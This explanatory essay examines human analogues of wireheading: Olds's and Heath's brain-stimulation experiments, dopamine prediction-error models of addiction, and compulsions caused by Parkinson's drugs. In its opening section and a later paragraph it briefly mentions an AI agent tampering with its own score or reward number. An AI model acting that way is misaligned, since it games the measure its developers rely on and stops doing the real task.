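# Human analogues of wireheading: addiction, dopamine drugs and deep brain stimulation

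## What wireheading means and how the brain learns from reward

Wireheading is acting directly on one's own reward signal instead of obtaining what the signal exists to track. In an animal, the reward signal is the brain activity that makes an experience worth repeating, and it evolved to track things such as food, water and sex. Someone who could trigger that activity at will, with a wire or a chemical, would have the signal without getting any of those things. AI researchers use the same word for a machine that tampers with its own score. No human is a pure example, but addictive drugs, the dopamine drugs that treat Parkinson's disease and electrodes deep in the brain all act on the human reward system, and the people affected can report what that is like and whether they want it to continue.

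Writers define wireheading more or less broadly. LessWrong's *Wireheading*, a reference entry on an internet forum about rationality and AI, gives a narrow sense, the artificial stimulation of the brain to produce pleasure, and a broad one that covers any "counterfeit utility", with cocaine, heroin, cigarettes and gambling among its examples. The essayist Brian Tomasik (2014) defines wireheading as faking one's reward signals, and reports a friend's suggestion that junk food, video games and sex with birth control are moving society as a whole in that direction. Used that broadly, the word covers almost any pleasure that no longer helps anyone survive, which is too much. The narrow sense is too narrow because it requires pleasure, and it is doubtful whether the most famous electrodes produced much of it.

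The "wire" in "wireheading" refers to an electrode in the brain. James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University, noticed that a rat with such an electrode kept returning to the spot where it had last received a pulse of current, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999). He and Peter Milner announced the discovery in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954), and rats were soon pressing pedals for no reward except the current. Olds reported rates as high as 7,000 presses an hour in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (1958). One rat kept up more than 2,000 an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again. Well-fed rats crossed an electrified grid to reach the pedal, and they tolerated more painful shocks to the feet than rats crossing for food after 24 hours without eating. The psychiatrist Robert Heath,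 at Tulane University, later gave push-buttons to a handful of psychiatric patients with electrodes in their brains. One of them, a 24-year-old man known as B-19, pressed about 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested vigorously when it ended, according to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*. The term "wirehead" comes from a 1969 novella by the science-fiction writer Larry Niven, in which a man starves to death with a current running into his pleasure centre.

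### Learning from prediction errors

An animal that learns from reward needs a running estimate of how good its present situation is, and it learns by correcting that estimate. The estimated value of a situation s, written V(s), is all the reward the animal can expect from then on, with later reward counting for less.

Experiments on rats in the 1960s showed that an outcome has to be surprising to set off the correction. Leon Kamin trained rats until one cue fully predicted an outcome, then presented a second cue together with the first. The rats learned nothing about the second cue, although the outcome followed it just as closely. Psychologists call this blocking, and it rules out the idea that animals simply link whatever occurs together. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner expressed the role of surprise in an equation in 1972. In the 1980s, the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew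 Barto extended the equation from whole trials to successive moments, in an algorithm called temporal difference learning. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) trace these ideas from the animal laboratory to machine learning and back in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*.

The algorithm works on one step at a time. The learner moves from situation s to the next situation, s′, collects whatever reward r comes on the way, and computes the reward prediction error, δ:

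δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The first two terms are what the step turned out to be worth: the reward in hand, plus the value of the place the learner has reached. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, scales that second part down because the reward in it is still to come. The last term is what the learner had expected. If δ is positive, things went better than expected, and if it is negative, worse. The learner then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new evidence:

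V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Here α is the learning rate, also between 0 and 1.

Suppose a monkey sees a light, then a spout swings towards its mouth, then it gets juice worth 10 units. γ is 0.9, α is 0.5, and the values of the light and the spout both start at zero. On the first trial, nothing changes when the spout appears, because there is no juice yet and both values are zero. When the juice arrives, δ is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, and the value of the spout rises to 5. On the second trial, the step from light to spout still brings no juice, but the spout now has value, so δ is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 and the value of the light rises to 2.25. When the juice arrives, δ is 10 + 0 − 5 = 5, half what it was on the first trial.

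| Trial | δ, light to spout | V(light) afterwards | δ, juice arrives | V(spout) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| After many | 0 | 9 | 0 | 10 |

By the end of learning, the juice is as good as before but no longer produces an error. The error now occurs when the light appears. The monkey can't predict the light, so the moment before it has a value near zero, and the light's appearance yields δ = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. If the experimenter now withholds the juice, δ when the juice was due is 0 − 10 = −10, and the value of the spout drops back to 5.

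### The evidence that dopamine carries the error

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague described midbrain neurons in macaques that behaved in this way. The neurons release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in movement, motivation and learning. They fired more at an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one, kept firing at the same rate when a fully expected reward arrived, and fired less when an expected reward failed to come. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons in those experiments responded like this. Dudhabhate and Costa rank this pattern among the most replicated findings in neuroscience.

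To test whether dopamine firing causes learning, and doesn't just match an equation, researchers have to produce the signal artificially. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used Kamin's design and activated rats' dopamine neurons with light when blocking should have prevented learning. The rats learned about the redundant cue anyway. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, replaced the natural reward entirely. Their mice smelled an odour and then, on three trials out of four, received a burst of light that made dopamine fibres release dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region at the base of the forebrain that is central to motivation. The team matched the burst's effect to that of a drop of water. Over training, the odour itself began to evoke dopamine, and dopamine dipped when the burst failed to come. The mice also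 moved their faces more in anticipation after that odour than after one that predicted nothing, so they had learned to anticipate the release of their own dopamine without any natural reward. The effects were small, with the odour response and the dip at about 5 per cent of the response to unexpected water, and an earlier study had not found them.

Other findings also fit the theory poorly. Dopamine neurons that project to different regions behave differently, and the activity of many does not resemble a prediction error at all. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine release in rats also followed errors in predicting neutral cues that had no reward attached. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers either to improve the temporal difference account substantially or to abandon it. The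 results of the stimulation experiments would hold either way, and they matter most for wireheading because they show that a brief rise in dopamine can change what an animal expects and pursues, whether or not anything good has happened.

### Wanting and liking

These findings do not show that dopamine produces pleasure. Wanting is the motivational pull of a thing and liking is the pleasure it gives, and one can occur without the other. *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) reviews the evidence, much of which comes from facial reactions. Rats, like human infants, lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one. Rats that have lost about 99 per cent of their dopamine still lick their lips at sugar, although they will not seek out food and have to be fed artificially. Parkinson's patients, who also have too little dopamine, rate sweetness as other people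 do. Conversely, electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, a site Olds often used, made rats eat at least four times as much as normal, but their faces showed no extra pleasure and occasionally showed disgust. Liking seems to depend on much smaller patches of tissue, each about a cubic millimetre in the rat, where opioids (the brain's own or injected ones) can double the lip-licking.

The distinction affects how we interpret the case of B-19. Heath wrote that the current gave him "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth". Berridge and Kringelbach point out that Heath never quoted the patient himself as calling it pleasant, and that the current made him want sex more but never replaced sex. Heath's own 1963 paper on two patients, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, concluded that people will press at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. Heath observed B-19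 directly, which his critics did not, and they accept that stimulating some part of the brain may produce real enjoyment. But the case documents B-19's pressing well, while the evidence for the popular picture of a blissful wirehead is thin.

### Where a drug or a current can act

An outside influence can act on the reward, the learning signal, or the strength of motivation. If it acts on the reward (r in the equation), the brain registers something good when little or nothing good has happened. If it acts on the learning signal (δ), the brain raises its estimates even though nothing went better than expected. If it acts on motivation, the person feels a stronger desire for things they already value, even if they have learned nothing new about them.

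Adding to r and adding to δ both raise V, but their effects differ with repetition. A learner comes to expect a counterfeit reward, just as the monkey came to expect the juice, and the error shrinks to zero. Expectation cannot cancel a boost added after the subtraction, so the error does not shrink away. Real interventions can fall between these two cases. In the experiment by Campbell and colleagues, the dopamine response to the light burst became smaller once the mice expected it, so even direct stimulation of dopamine fibres behaved partly like an ordinary reward. The equation describes only how estimates change and leaves out motivation. The speed of a change in dopamine is a rough guide to whether it will affect learning or motivation. Scientific American's *Dopamine* reports a 2016 study in rats in which second-to-second changes in dopamine fitted the learning account, while changes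 over minutes went with changes in motivation.

Drugs of abuse act mainly on the learning signal. Cocaine and amphetamine raise dopamine soon after use, whether or not the experience is better than expected. They also affect liking and wanting. Both drugs prompt the brain to release its own opioids, which may account for some of the euphoria, and repeated use can make the wanting system oversensitive (incentive sensitization). Heroin, itself an opioid, acts more directly on liking. Drug use resembles wireheading in that people do it to themselves on purpose, but it does not fully fit the definition because a drug may also dull pain, hold off withdrawal or bring company, and a person can want those things for their own sake.

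Dopamine agonists, such as the Parkinson's drug pramipexole, stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Pramipexole does this for hours, whatever the patient is doing. Its main effect on the reward system is to strengthen motivation, though it can also distort learning. Some patients begin to gamble, shop or seek sex compulsively, typically without reporting intense pleasure. This differs from wireheading because they took the drug to help them move, and their compulsions are for things in the world rather than for stimulation of their own brains. A patient playing a slot machine wants a real win, and a fake one would satisfy them no more than it would anyone else.

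The effect of electrodes depends on who controls the current. Olds's rats got a pulse of at most half a second straight after each press, which is the right timing to teach an animal to press again, and the current also increased wanting. Modern deep brain stimulation runs continuously, whatever the patient does, so it acts chiefly on motivation and mood. Berridge and Kringelbach retell the case of a depressed man in Cologne with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens. When his doctors turned on the current, he could not identify any change, but he remarked that he had never visited the cathedral and intended to, and he went the day after the operation. Like most patients, he did not choose the site or the current. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* describes a self-stimulation experiment, published by Heath's group in 1963, on a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight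 brain structures. Even in that experiment, the researchers kept changing what his lever and button did. Olds's rats had more control over their own stimulation than most patients have had, though they did not know what they were giving up for it.

Another reason no human case fits the definition perfectly is that the definition assumes a single reward signal. An artificial agent may have exactly one, stored as a number in a known place. In the human brain, learning, wanting and liking are at least partly separate, and dopamine neurons do not all signal the same thing, so each drug or electrode affects only part of the reward system.

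### Endorsement, and when to ask about it

A man who craves cocaine may wish that he did not. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt built an account of the will on this observation in his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, and a second-order desire is a desire about one's desires. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving in order to understand them, but does not want to act on it. So Frankfurt emphasized a stronger attitude, the second-order volition, which is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves one to act.

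Frankfurt's unwilling addict has two conflicting desires, to take the drug and to refrain, and wants the second to win. When he gives in to the craving, he feels moved by a force other than his own will. The willing addict has the same physical craving but is glad of it, and would try to restore it if it began to fade. An observer who only counted doses could not tell the two apart. Frankfurt's third figure, the wanton, has no view about which of his desires should prevail. In the sense that matters for wireheading, endorsing a desire means approving, on reflection, of having it and being moved by it. Of the three, only the willing addict endorses his craving.

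Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order desires are still only desires, and asked why they should have any special authority. The objection is strong in the case of drugs, because a drug that can produce a craving can perhaps also produce approval of the craving. In that case, the willing addict is just the one the drug has changed more thoroughly, so it matters when one asks addicts whether they approve of their craving.

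Before exposure, a person judges the drug or electrical current by values it has not yet changed. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2013) explains in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that he does not become a methamphetamine addict because he can foresee that he would stop valuing his health and his relations with his wife, which he values now. Tomasik thinks that any agent's choice depends mainly on which values it uses to evaluate the change. An agent will tend to refuse if it uses the values it holds beforehand, but has every reason to accept if it uses those it will hold afterwards. The weakness of the earlier judgement is that the person has not yet experienced the drug or current. Patients also usually consent to something else, such as relief from tremor, and may not know that the treatment could change their desires.

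During exposure, the person knows exactly what the state is like but judges it with a brain that is in that state. After exposure, the person can compare the two conditions from memory, but by then debts or a broken marriage may affect the comparison. In addiction, the craving can also outlast the drug for so long that it is hard to say when the period after exposure begins.

The answers can differ widely, as they did for a patient whom Scientific American calls Stephanie. She developed Parkinson's disease at 29, took pramipexole, and began to overeat, gamble and drive from one petrol station to the next buying lottery tickets. This seemed to her "the right thing to do". When she stopped the drug, the desires vanished overnight, and the things she had craved now bored or repelled her. Some years later her symptoms worsened and she agreed to try another agonist, this time knowing what the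 first had done. She was soon spending hours on websites for people looking for affairs. She did not act on the urge, because part of her "still knew that was wrong", and she stopped taking the drug.

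## How addictive drugs take over the brain's learning signal

Cocaine, amphetamine, heroin and nicotine have little in common chemically, yet all four raise dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. Normally a dopamine neuron fires, releases dopamine into the gap between itself and the next cell, and then pumps it back in through a protein called the transporter. The neuroscientist David Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, and the philosopher Richard Holton with the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice* (2013), describe where the drugs interfere with this cycle:

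- Cocaine blocks the transporter, so dopamine stays in the gap for longer.
- Amphetamine makes the neuron release more of its stored dopamine, and perhaps slows the pumping back as well.
- Heroin and other opioids act indirectly. Neighbouring cells hold dopamine neurons back with an inhibitory messenger called GABA. Opioids reduce the GABA, and more dopamine comes out.
- Nicotine activates receptors for acetylcholine, another messenger, in the part of the midbrain where many dopamine neurons lie, and makes those neurons fire in bursts. A cigarette gets nicotine to the brain within 10 seconds, according to WHF's *Nicotine and Cardiovascular Health*, a policy brief, which adds that this speed may itself contribute to dependence.

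The brain cancels the response to expected juice before the dopamine neuron fires. Cocaine acts after the neuron fires, blocking the transporter that clears dopamine from the gap between neurons, so more dopamine stays there however accurate the prediction was. Nicotine and heroin also raise dopamine chemically, but they do so by acting on the firing itself. Even in a person who has taken cocaine many times and expects its effect, dopamine still rises. It is less clear how much expectation reduces this rise, since Campbell and colleagues found that mice released less dopamine in response to a burst of light once they expected it.

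### Redish's model

Redish had put the idea into an equation in 2004, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*. In simplified form, it changes the prediction error to:

δ = max(r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D)

D is the drug's direct effect on dopamine, and "max" means the larger of the two quantities in the brackets. The drug therefore adds D to the error and stops the error from falling below D.

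The second effect matters more. If the drug only added D, the learner would come to expect a reward of r + D, and the error δ would shrink to zero as it does for any other reward. The boost to δ persists only if the drug also sets a floor that δ cannot fall below, however much reward the learner expects.

In this example, the reward r is 1, the drug effect D is 0.5, the learning rate α is 0.1, and nothing of value follows. An ordinary reward has no D, so its value V rises by a tenth of the remaining distance to 1 on each trial and levels off there. For the drug, the prediction error δ on the first trial is 1 − 0 + 0.5 = 1.5, and V rises to 0.15. For about ten trials, V grows as it would for an ordinary reward of 1.5. On the eleventh trial V passes 1, which makes r − V negative. Because δ cannot fall below D, it then stays at 0.5, and V rises by 0.05 on every trial.

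| Trial | δ, ordinary reward | V afterwards | δ, drug | V afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 2.98 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 5.48 |
| 200 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 10.48 |

V is supposed to estimate future reward, but by the hundredth dose it is more than five times the reward the drug delivers and mostly reflects how many doses the learner has taken. This is a clear mathematical example of wireheading through the learning signal, and it doesn't assume that the drug is especially pleasant.

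In his own simulations, Redish made D much smaller, 0.025 against a reward of 1. Early use then depends almost entirely on the reward, and D dominates only after many doses. He used this to explain how casual use becomes compulsive even though each dose has the same effect. The simulated user could still turn the drug down for a large enough alternative. It also used less of the drug when the cost rose, but cut back less than it did with natural rewards. On this last point, Redish was arguing against the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, whose 1988 theory of "rational addiction" treats addicts as people who maximize their own satisfaction over time. In Redish's model, the addict ends up choosing a smaller reward over larger ones, which someone maximizing their satisfaction would not do.

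The model also predicts two surges of dopamine in an experienced user, one at the cue and another when the drug arrives. A natural reward would produce only the surge at the cue. An earlier experiment on rats trained to associate a sound and light with cocaine had found both surges. Later work found that the surge at the cue occurred in one part of the nucleus accumbens (the core) and the surge from the drug in another (the shell), whereas the model has only one learning signal.

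### Do drugs defeat blocking?

Blocking, the failure to learn about a cue that adds no new information, is a harder test of the model. With food, such a cue gains no value because δ is already zero. With a drug whose D is 0.5, δ cannot fall below 0.5, so the cue should gain value on every trial. Redish therefore predicted that blocking would not occur with cocaine and other addictive drugs.

Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this with cocaine in 2007, in an experiment described in *A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction* (Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues, 2009). One group of rats heard a tone whenever they gave themselves cocaine, and a second group gave themselves cocaine with no signal. Both groups then took cocaine with the tone and a light together. When the researchers tested the light alone, it had become rewarding for the second group but not for the first. Having already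 learned about the tone, the first group did not learn to value the light, as would have happened with food.

Redish himself reports that the data from a 2010 experiment also did not fit the model. Rats learned to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, and then the researchers removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. In the model, even a small dose adds value, so the remaining lever should have become more attractive.

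Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, suspected that cocaine was the wrong drug for the test. Prediction errors seem to depend on brief bursts of firing by dopamine neurons. Cocaine leaves more dopamine in the gap between neurons, but some of it acts back on the dopamine neurons and makes them fire less. Nicotine increases the bursts. The team implanted catheters in 134 male rats and rewarded them with either nicotine or food pellets. For ten days, half the groups received a first cue together with the reward, and the other half received them separately. For the next four days, a second cue accompanied the reward in every group. The rats could then press one lever that switched on a cue and another that did nothing. A rat with no interest in the cue would make about half its presses on each lever.

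With food, the rats showed blocking. They made 69 per cent of their presses for the second cue if it had been informative and 59 per cent if the first cue had made it redundant. With nicotine, the figures were 55 and 57 per cent, neither reliably different from 50. The nicotine rats had failed to learn about the second cue even when it was informative, so the similarity of their two figures is not evidence that blocking was absent.

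The support for Redish's model comes from seven rats, the quarter that had pressed most for the first nicotine cue. They made 91 per cent of their presses for the first cue and 74 per cent for the second. In eight comparable rats given food, the figure fell from 92 to 66 per cent. Only the fall in the food group was statistically significant. Jaffe and colleagues concluded that strong responders to nicotine do not show blocking, but with seven animals a real fall could easily miss significance. Redish later wrote that most of the rats showed normal blocking with nicotine while the high responders did not, which is more clear-cut than the data justify. The experiments count against the model as an account of cocaine in the average rat. It may still describe a vulnerable minority, which would make sense because most people who try a drug never become addicted, but seven rats are too few to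 establish that.

### What later models changed

Redish never thought that the value of a drug could grow for ever. He called it "highly unlikely" in the 2004 paper, and suggested that each dose might make dopamine 1 per cent less effective, which keeps V finite. Dezfouli and colleagues objected that this solves the problem of infinite values without explaining what use such a factor would be to a decision-maker. They proposed a different brake. In their model the brain measures every reward against a baseline, ρ, which is normally the average reward it has been getting:

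δ = max(r + V(s′) − V(s) + D, D) − ρ

Repeated doses slowly push the baseline, ρ, above that average, and each natural reward lets it fall back a little. When D is 0.5, the smallest possible error drops to zero once ρ reaches 0.5, so V can stop rising. If ρ goes higher, V starts to fall. Blocking also returns, because a fully expected dose no longer produces an error. The simulated user still becomes insensitive to punishment after long use, as some rats do, because V climbs high before it stops.

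The brain applies the same baseline to everything else, so food, money and company also come to seem less valuable. Redish's original model left the user's response to ordinary rewards intact, which Dezfouli and colleagues considered its most serious fault. The evidence supports this criticism. *Reduced neural encoding of utility prediction errors in cocaine addiction* compared brain scans of chronic cocaine users and other people, and found weaker error signals in the users.

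It is less clear whether a raised baseline is the right explanation. If it is, good surprises should be smaller and disappointments larger. *Temporal difference error prediction signal dysregulation in cocaine dependence* found roughly this pattern in people, although in several brain regions and not specifically in dopamine neurons, and a dose of cocaine shortly before the task did not change it. Recordings from rats' dopamine neurons fit only partly. In *Expectancy-Related Changes in Dopaminergic Error Signals Are Impaired by Cocaine Self-Administration* (2019), neurons in rats that had taken cocaine responded to unexpected rewards more weakly and with less precise timing, but they also failed to pause when an expected reward did not come. A learner with that defect would miss disappointments, which is the opposite of what a raised baseline implies. The paper attributes the change to poorer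 information about what to expect.

Neither model explains relapse, because in both the value of the drug decays once the person stops taking it. Redish and colleagues addressed this in *Reconciling reinforcement learning models with behavioral extinction and renewal* (2007). Animals that have stopped responding to a cue often start again very quickly, so they cannot simply have unlearned its value. In the revised model, a better-than-expected outcome raises the value of a situation, but a worse-than-expected one leads the learner to conclude that it is in a different situation, so the old value remains. A smoker who has stopped craving cigarettes in a clinic could then crave them again in the pub where they used to smoke.

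### Wanting more without learning more

In 1993, Berridge and Terry Robinson, his colleague at the University of Michigan, proposed a different theory, called incentive sensitization. According to this theory, repeated drug use makes the brain's dopamine system respond more and more strongly to the drug and to cues associated with it. The change can last for years, and it increases wanting without increasing liking. Holton and Berridge describe addicts who regard their drug as "nasty, damaging, and worthless in every respect" but still want it intensely.

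Redish's model can also produce strong desire without pleasure, and Redish pointed out that V is closer to wanting than to liking. The model differs from Robinson and Berridge's theory on whether wanting can change without new experience of the reward. In the model, V changes only when the learner takes a step and computes an error. According to Robinson and Berridge, a change in brain state can immediately multiply a cue's pull without changing what the person has learned about it. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) expresses this mathematically by combining a cue's learned value with the brain's state when the animal meets the cue again.

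Cindy Wyvell and Berridge tested the idea in rats. The rats learned to press a lever for sugar and, on separate days, learned that a sound meant free sugar. The researchers then injected tiny amounts of amphetamine into the brains of one group and an inactive substance into the brains of a control group, and let both groups press the lever with no sugar available. When it was quiet, the amphetamine rats pressed no more than the controls. While the sound played, both groups pressed more, but the amphetamine rats pressed over four times as fast as before and more than 50 per cent faster than the controls. Amphetamine did not make the rats lick their lips more when they tasted sugar.

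This is hard to explain by learning alone, because the sound had not led to any sugar during the test, so the rats had no reason to raise their estimate of its value. But the experiment only shows what extra dopamine does while it is present, and the theory also requires a change that outlasts the drug. *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation* comes closer to testing that. Rats learned about a food cue, then received cocaine, and then went without it for a time. The researchers chose conditions in which a normal rat would hardly react to the cue. The control rats hardly reacted, while the cocaine rats pressed significantly more when the cue appeared. However, there were only 24 rats, and the difference between the groups was at the edge of statistical significance. The cue also signalled food, whereas people with addictions tend to lose interest in rewards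 other than the drug, so the theory still has to explain why sensitization ends up favouring the drug.

There is less evidence from humans. Scientific American reports a 2005 study of eight people addicted to cocaine who could give themselves the drug by pushing a button. Activity along their dopamine pathways peaked just before they pushed it. This timing fits a signal of wanting better than one of pleasure, although a learned expectation of the drug could produce the same peak.

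Holton and Berridge go further and deny that dopamine is a learning signal at all. They note that rats with almost no dopamine can still learn to find a food disgusting after it has made them sick, and that mice engineered to lack dopamine can learn simple associations. They also suggest that people may have misread Schultz's results. His monkeys' bodily state stayed constant while their learning varied, so a wanting signal would have risen and fallen exactly as a learning signal does. The rat and mouse findings are good reasons to think that animals can learn without dopamine, but they don't show that dopamine has no effect on learning when it is present. Experiments by Steinberg and by Campbell and their colleagues are strong evidence that it does have an effect, because rodents learned about a cue when their dopamine neurons or fibres were artificially activated. Addictive drugs probably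 affect both wanting and learning.

Robinson and Berridge reviewed their incentive-sensitization theory of addiction in 2025, some thirty years after they proposed it. They still defended its two main claims, that dopamine drives wanting but not liking, and that drugs sensitize the wanting system for a long time in some vulnerable people. They now also discuss gambling and other addictions that don't involve a drug, and patients who develop compulsions on dopamine medication.

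The two theories imply that addiction is a different kind of wireheading. If the drug has mainly corrupted V, the addict's brain misjudges what the drug is worth, and enough accurate experience should in principle correct the error. If the drug has mainly amplified wanting, the addict may already know exactly what it is worth, and more information will not help.

### Habit and relief from withdrawal

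Some researchers think addiction is largely a matter of habit. To test for habit, experimenters train a rat to press a lever for cheese, then make cheese disgusting to it by pairing it with a drug that causes nausea. If the rat keeps pressing, it is acting out of habit and not to get the cheese. Rats with a little training usually stop, while rats with a lot of training usually keep pressing. According to Redish, several studies suggest that cocaine, amphetamine and alcohol make behaviour more habitual.

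A similar test on people compared 72 cocaine users who met the criteria for dependence with 53 people who had no history of drug or alcohol abuse. Both groups learned to perform actions that earned points towards money or avoided an electric shock, and the researchers then reduced the value of some outcomes. The cocaine users behaved more habitually and adjusted less to the change, according to Science in the Classroom's *How cocaine addiction can change the brain*. This comparison cannot show whether cocaine caused the difference or whether habit-prone people are more likely to become dependent.

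Habit helps to explain why a smoker reaches for a cigarette without thinking, but it is much worse at explaining the rest of addiction. As Redish observes, a person who robs a shop to pay for drugs is carrying out a plan, and probably not a well-practised one. Holton and Berridge add that habits take over when people are distracted, whereas an addict is in most danger when thinking hard about the drug.

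The withdrawal account starts from the unpleasant after-effects of drugs. The psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit argued in 1974 that the brain responds to a drug's pleasant effect with an opposing reaction. With repetition, the pleasant effect weakens and the reaction strengthens, until the person takes the drug mainly to get back to normal. There is good evidence that something like this happens. *Persistent Anhedonia After Intermittent Long-Access Nicotine Self-Administration in Rats* gave rats access to nicotine for 23 hours at a time, three times a week, and measured their reward thresholds, the smallest electrical current to the brain that a rat finds rewarding. For the first four weeks, stopping nicotine had no effect on the thresholds. In the fifth and seventh weeks, they rose significantly when the nicotine stopped, which suggests that the rats had become less able to feel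 reward without it. Rats with long access to cocaine show a similar rise, which led Dezfouli and colleagues to their baseline.

Relief from withdrawal cannot be the whole explanation, however. Cocaine is highly addictive but causes relatively mild withdrawal, and people relapse on heroin and alcohol long after the symptoms have gone. Holton and Berridge also argue that people who have been through withdrawal should be the least likely to take drugs, since they know how bad addiction is and have already endured the difficulty of stopping, yet they are much more likely to do so than people who never started. People who became addicted once may have been more vulnerable from the beginning, which weakens this comparison but not the evidence from the timing of relapse.

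These explanations are compatible. In 2008, Redish and colleagues proposed that addiction is a symptom with many possible causes, including runaway dopamine signals, premature habits, false beliefs about a drug and indifference to the future. On that view, Redish's 2004 model describes one way of becoming addicted, and a treatment will work only if it targets the cause of the particular person's addiction.

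### Mice that stimulate their own dopamine neurons

Drugs affect many systems at once, which makes it hard to know how much of addiction is due to dopamine. Researchers can isolate dopamine's effect by making a mouse's dopamine neurons produce a light-sensitive protein and running an optical fibre into its brain. The mouse can then press a lever to activate these neurons with light, and it gets no other reward. This is closer to wireheading than taking any drug, and more precise than Olds's electrodes, which stimulated whatever cells were nearby.

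Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues' *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* (2013) reports that mice readily learned to press a lever for bursts of light that stimulated these neurons, without ever having received a natural reward for pressing it. They did not slow down the way mice pressing for food do as they fill up. When the researchers changed the number of presses needed for each burst, the mice adjusted their pace, which suggested to Rossi and colleagues that they were trying to maintain a certain rate of stimulation. If so, "insatiable" may be the wrong word for these mice, since they did not want an unlimited amount.

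In experiments published in 2018, Vincent Pascoli, Christian Lüscher and colleagues in Geneva let mice stimulate their own dopamine neurons until the behaviour was well established, then added electric shocks to the feet. About 60 per cent of the mice persisted, and the rest largely gave up. *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* used a similar procedure. Mice poked their noses into a hole to get bursts of light, and in three daily one-hour sessions every third burst came with a half-second shock. Again, some mice carried on and others quickly cut back. The two groups had differed in their earlier self-stimulation, but not in how much work they would do for a single burst as the effort required kept rising. This suggests that the persistent mice did not simply value the light more.

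The Geneva group found that the mice that persisted had stronger connections from the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that helps to evaluate outcomes, to the dorsal striatum, which helps to select actions. When the researchers strengthened these connections in mice that had given up, the mice began to press despite the shocks. Weakening them in persistent mice had the opposite effect. The stronger connections were therefore a cause of the persistence.

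Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues (2022), in *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum*, studied mice that gave themselves cocaine. Again, only a fraction continued when they risked a shock. The researchers compared the currents through two types of receptor, a standard measure of how strong a connection between neurons is. In the persistent mice, the ratio was high in both main types of output neuron in the dorsal striatum.

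These results are hard to reconcile with a model in which a drug's value climbs until it outweighs any harm. Every mouse learned to activate its own dopamine neurons directly, yet a large minority stopped when it began to hurt. The mice that stopped differed from the others at least partly in the strength of a pathway from the cortex, outside the dopamine neurons that the light controlled.

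## Gambling, hypersexuality and other compulsions caused by dopamine agonists

Parkinson's disease kills dopamine neurons in the midbrain. Patients become slow and stiff, and often develop a tremor. Dopamine cannot pass from the blood into the brain, so doctors prescribe levodopa, which enters the brain and is converted into dopamine there. They also prescribe dopamine agonists, which act directly on dopamine receptors.

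Levodopa relieves the movement symptoms of Parkinson's better than dopamine agonists do. ICER's *Tavapadon for Parkinson's Disease* (2026), a draft review by an American institute that assesses new drugs, pooled trials in early Parkinson's. It estimated that levodopa improved scores on a standard movement examination by 6.3 points more than placebo, while agonists improved them by 4.4 points more than placebo. After some years on levodopa, however, each dose tends to wear off sooner, and many patients develop involuntary movements called dyskinesias.

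Doctors hoped that starting with an agonist would postpone these problems, especially in younger patients, who seem most prone to them. Trials completed by 2000 compared pramipexole and ropinirole with levodopa (Claassen, Kanoff and Wylie, 2013, *Dopamine Agonists and Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease*). The agonists caused fewer movement problems, but some patients had sudden sleep attacks, swollen limbs or hallucinations. Advertising also promoted the idea that agonists might slow the disease itself. Pramipexole and ropinirole replaced an older group of agonists that had fallen out of favour over fears of heart damage. Reports of patients starting to gamble compulsively appeared around the time the trials ended.

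Parkinson's disease damages the dopamine system unevenly. The neurons that supply dopamine to the movement areas die first, while those that supply the nucleus accumbens survive longer. A dose that restores movement may therefore be too high for the circuits involved in motivation.

### What patients do

Doctors call the compulsive behaviours caused by dopamine agonists impulse control disorders. The four main ones are compulsive gambling, hypersexuality, compulsive buying and binge eating. Scanferla and Djamshidian (2026) describe each in *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*.

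Patients with a gambling disorder keep gambling even though it is damaging their lives and their families'. Estimates of the share of people with Parkinson's who have the disorder range from 2.2 to 7 per cent. Stephanie, with her lottery tickets, was one of them.

Hypersexuality means strong, repeated sexual urges that the patient cannot control. It mostly affects men and tends to start earlier than the other compulsions. One person can have different compulsions at different times. Stephanie gambled while taking her first agonist but had sexual urges while taking her second. About half of affected patients have more than one compulsion.

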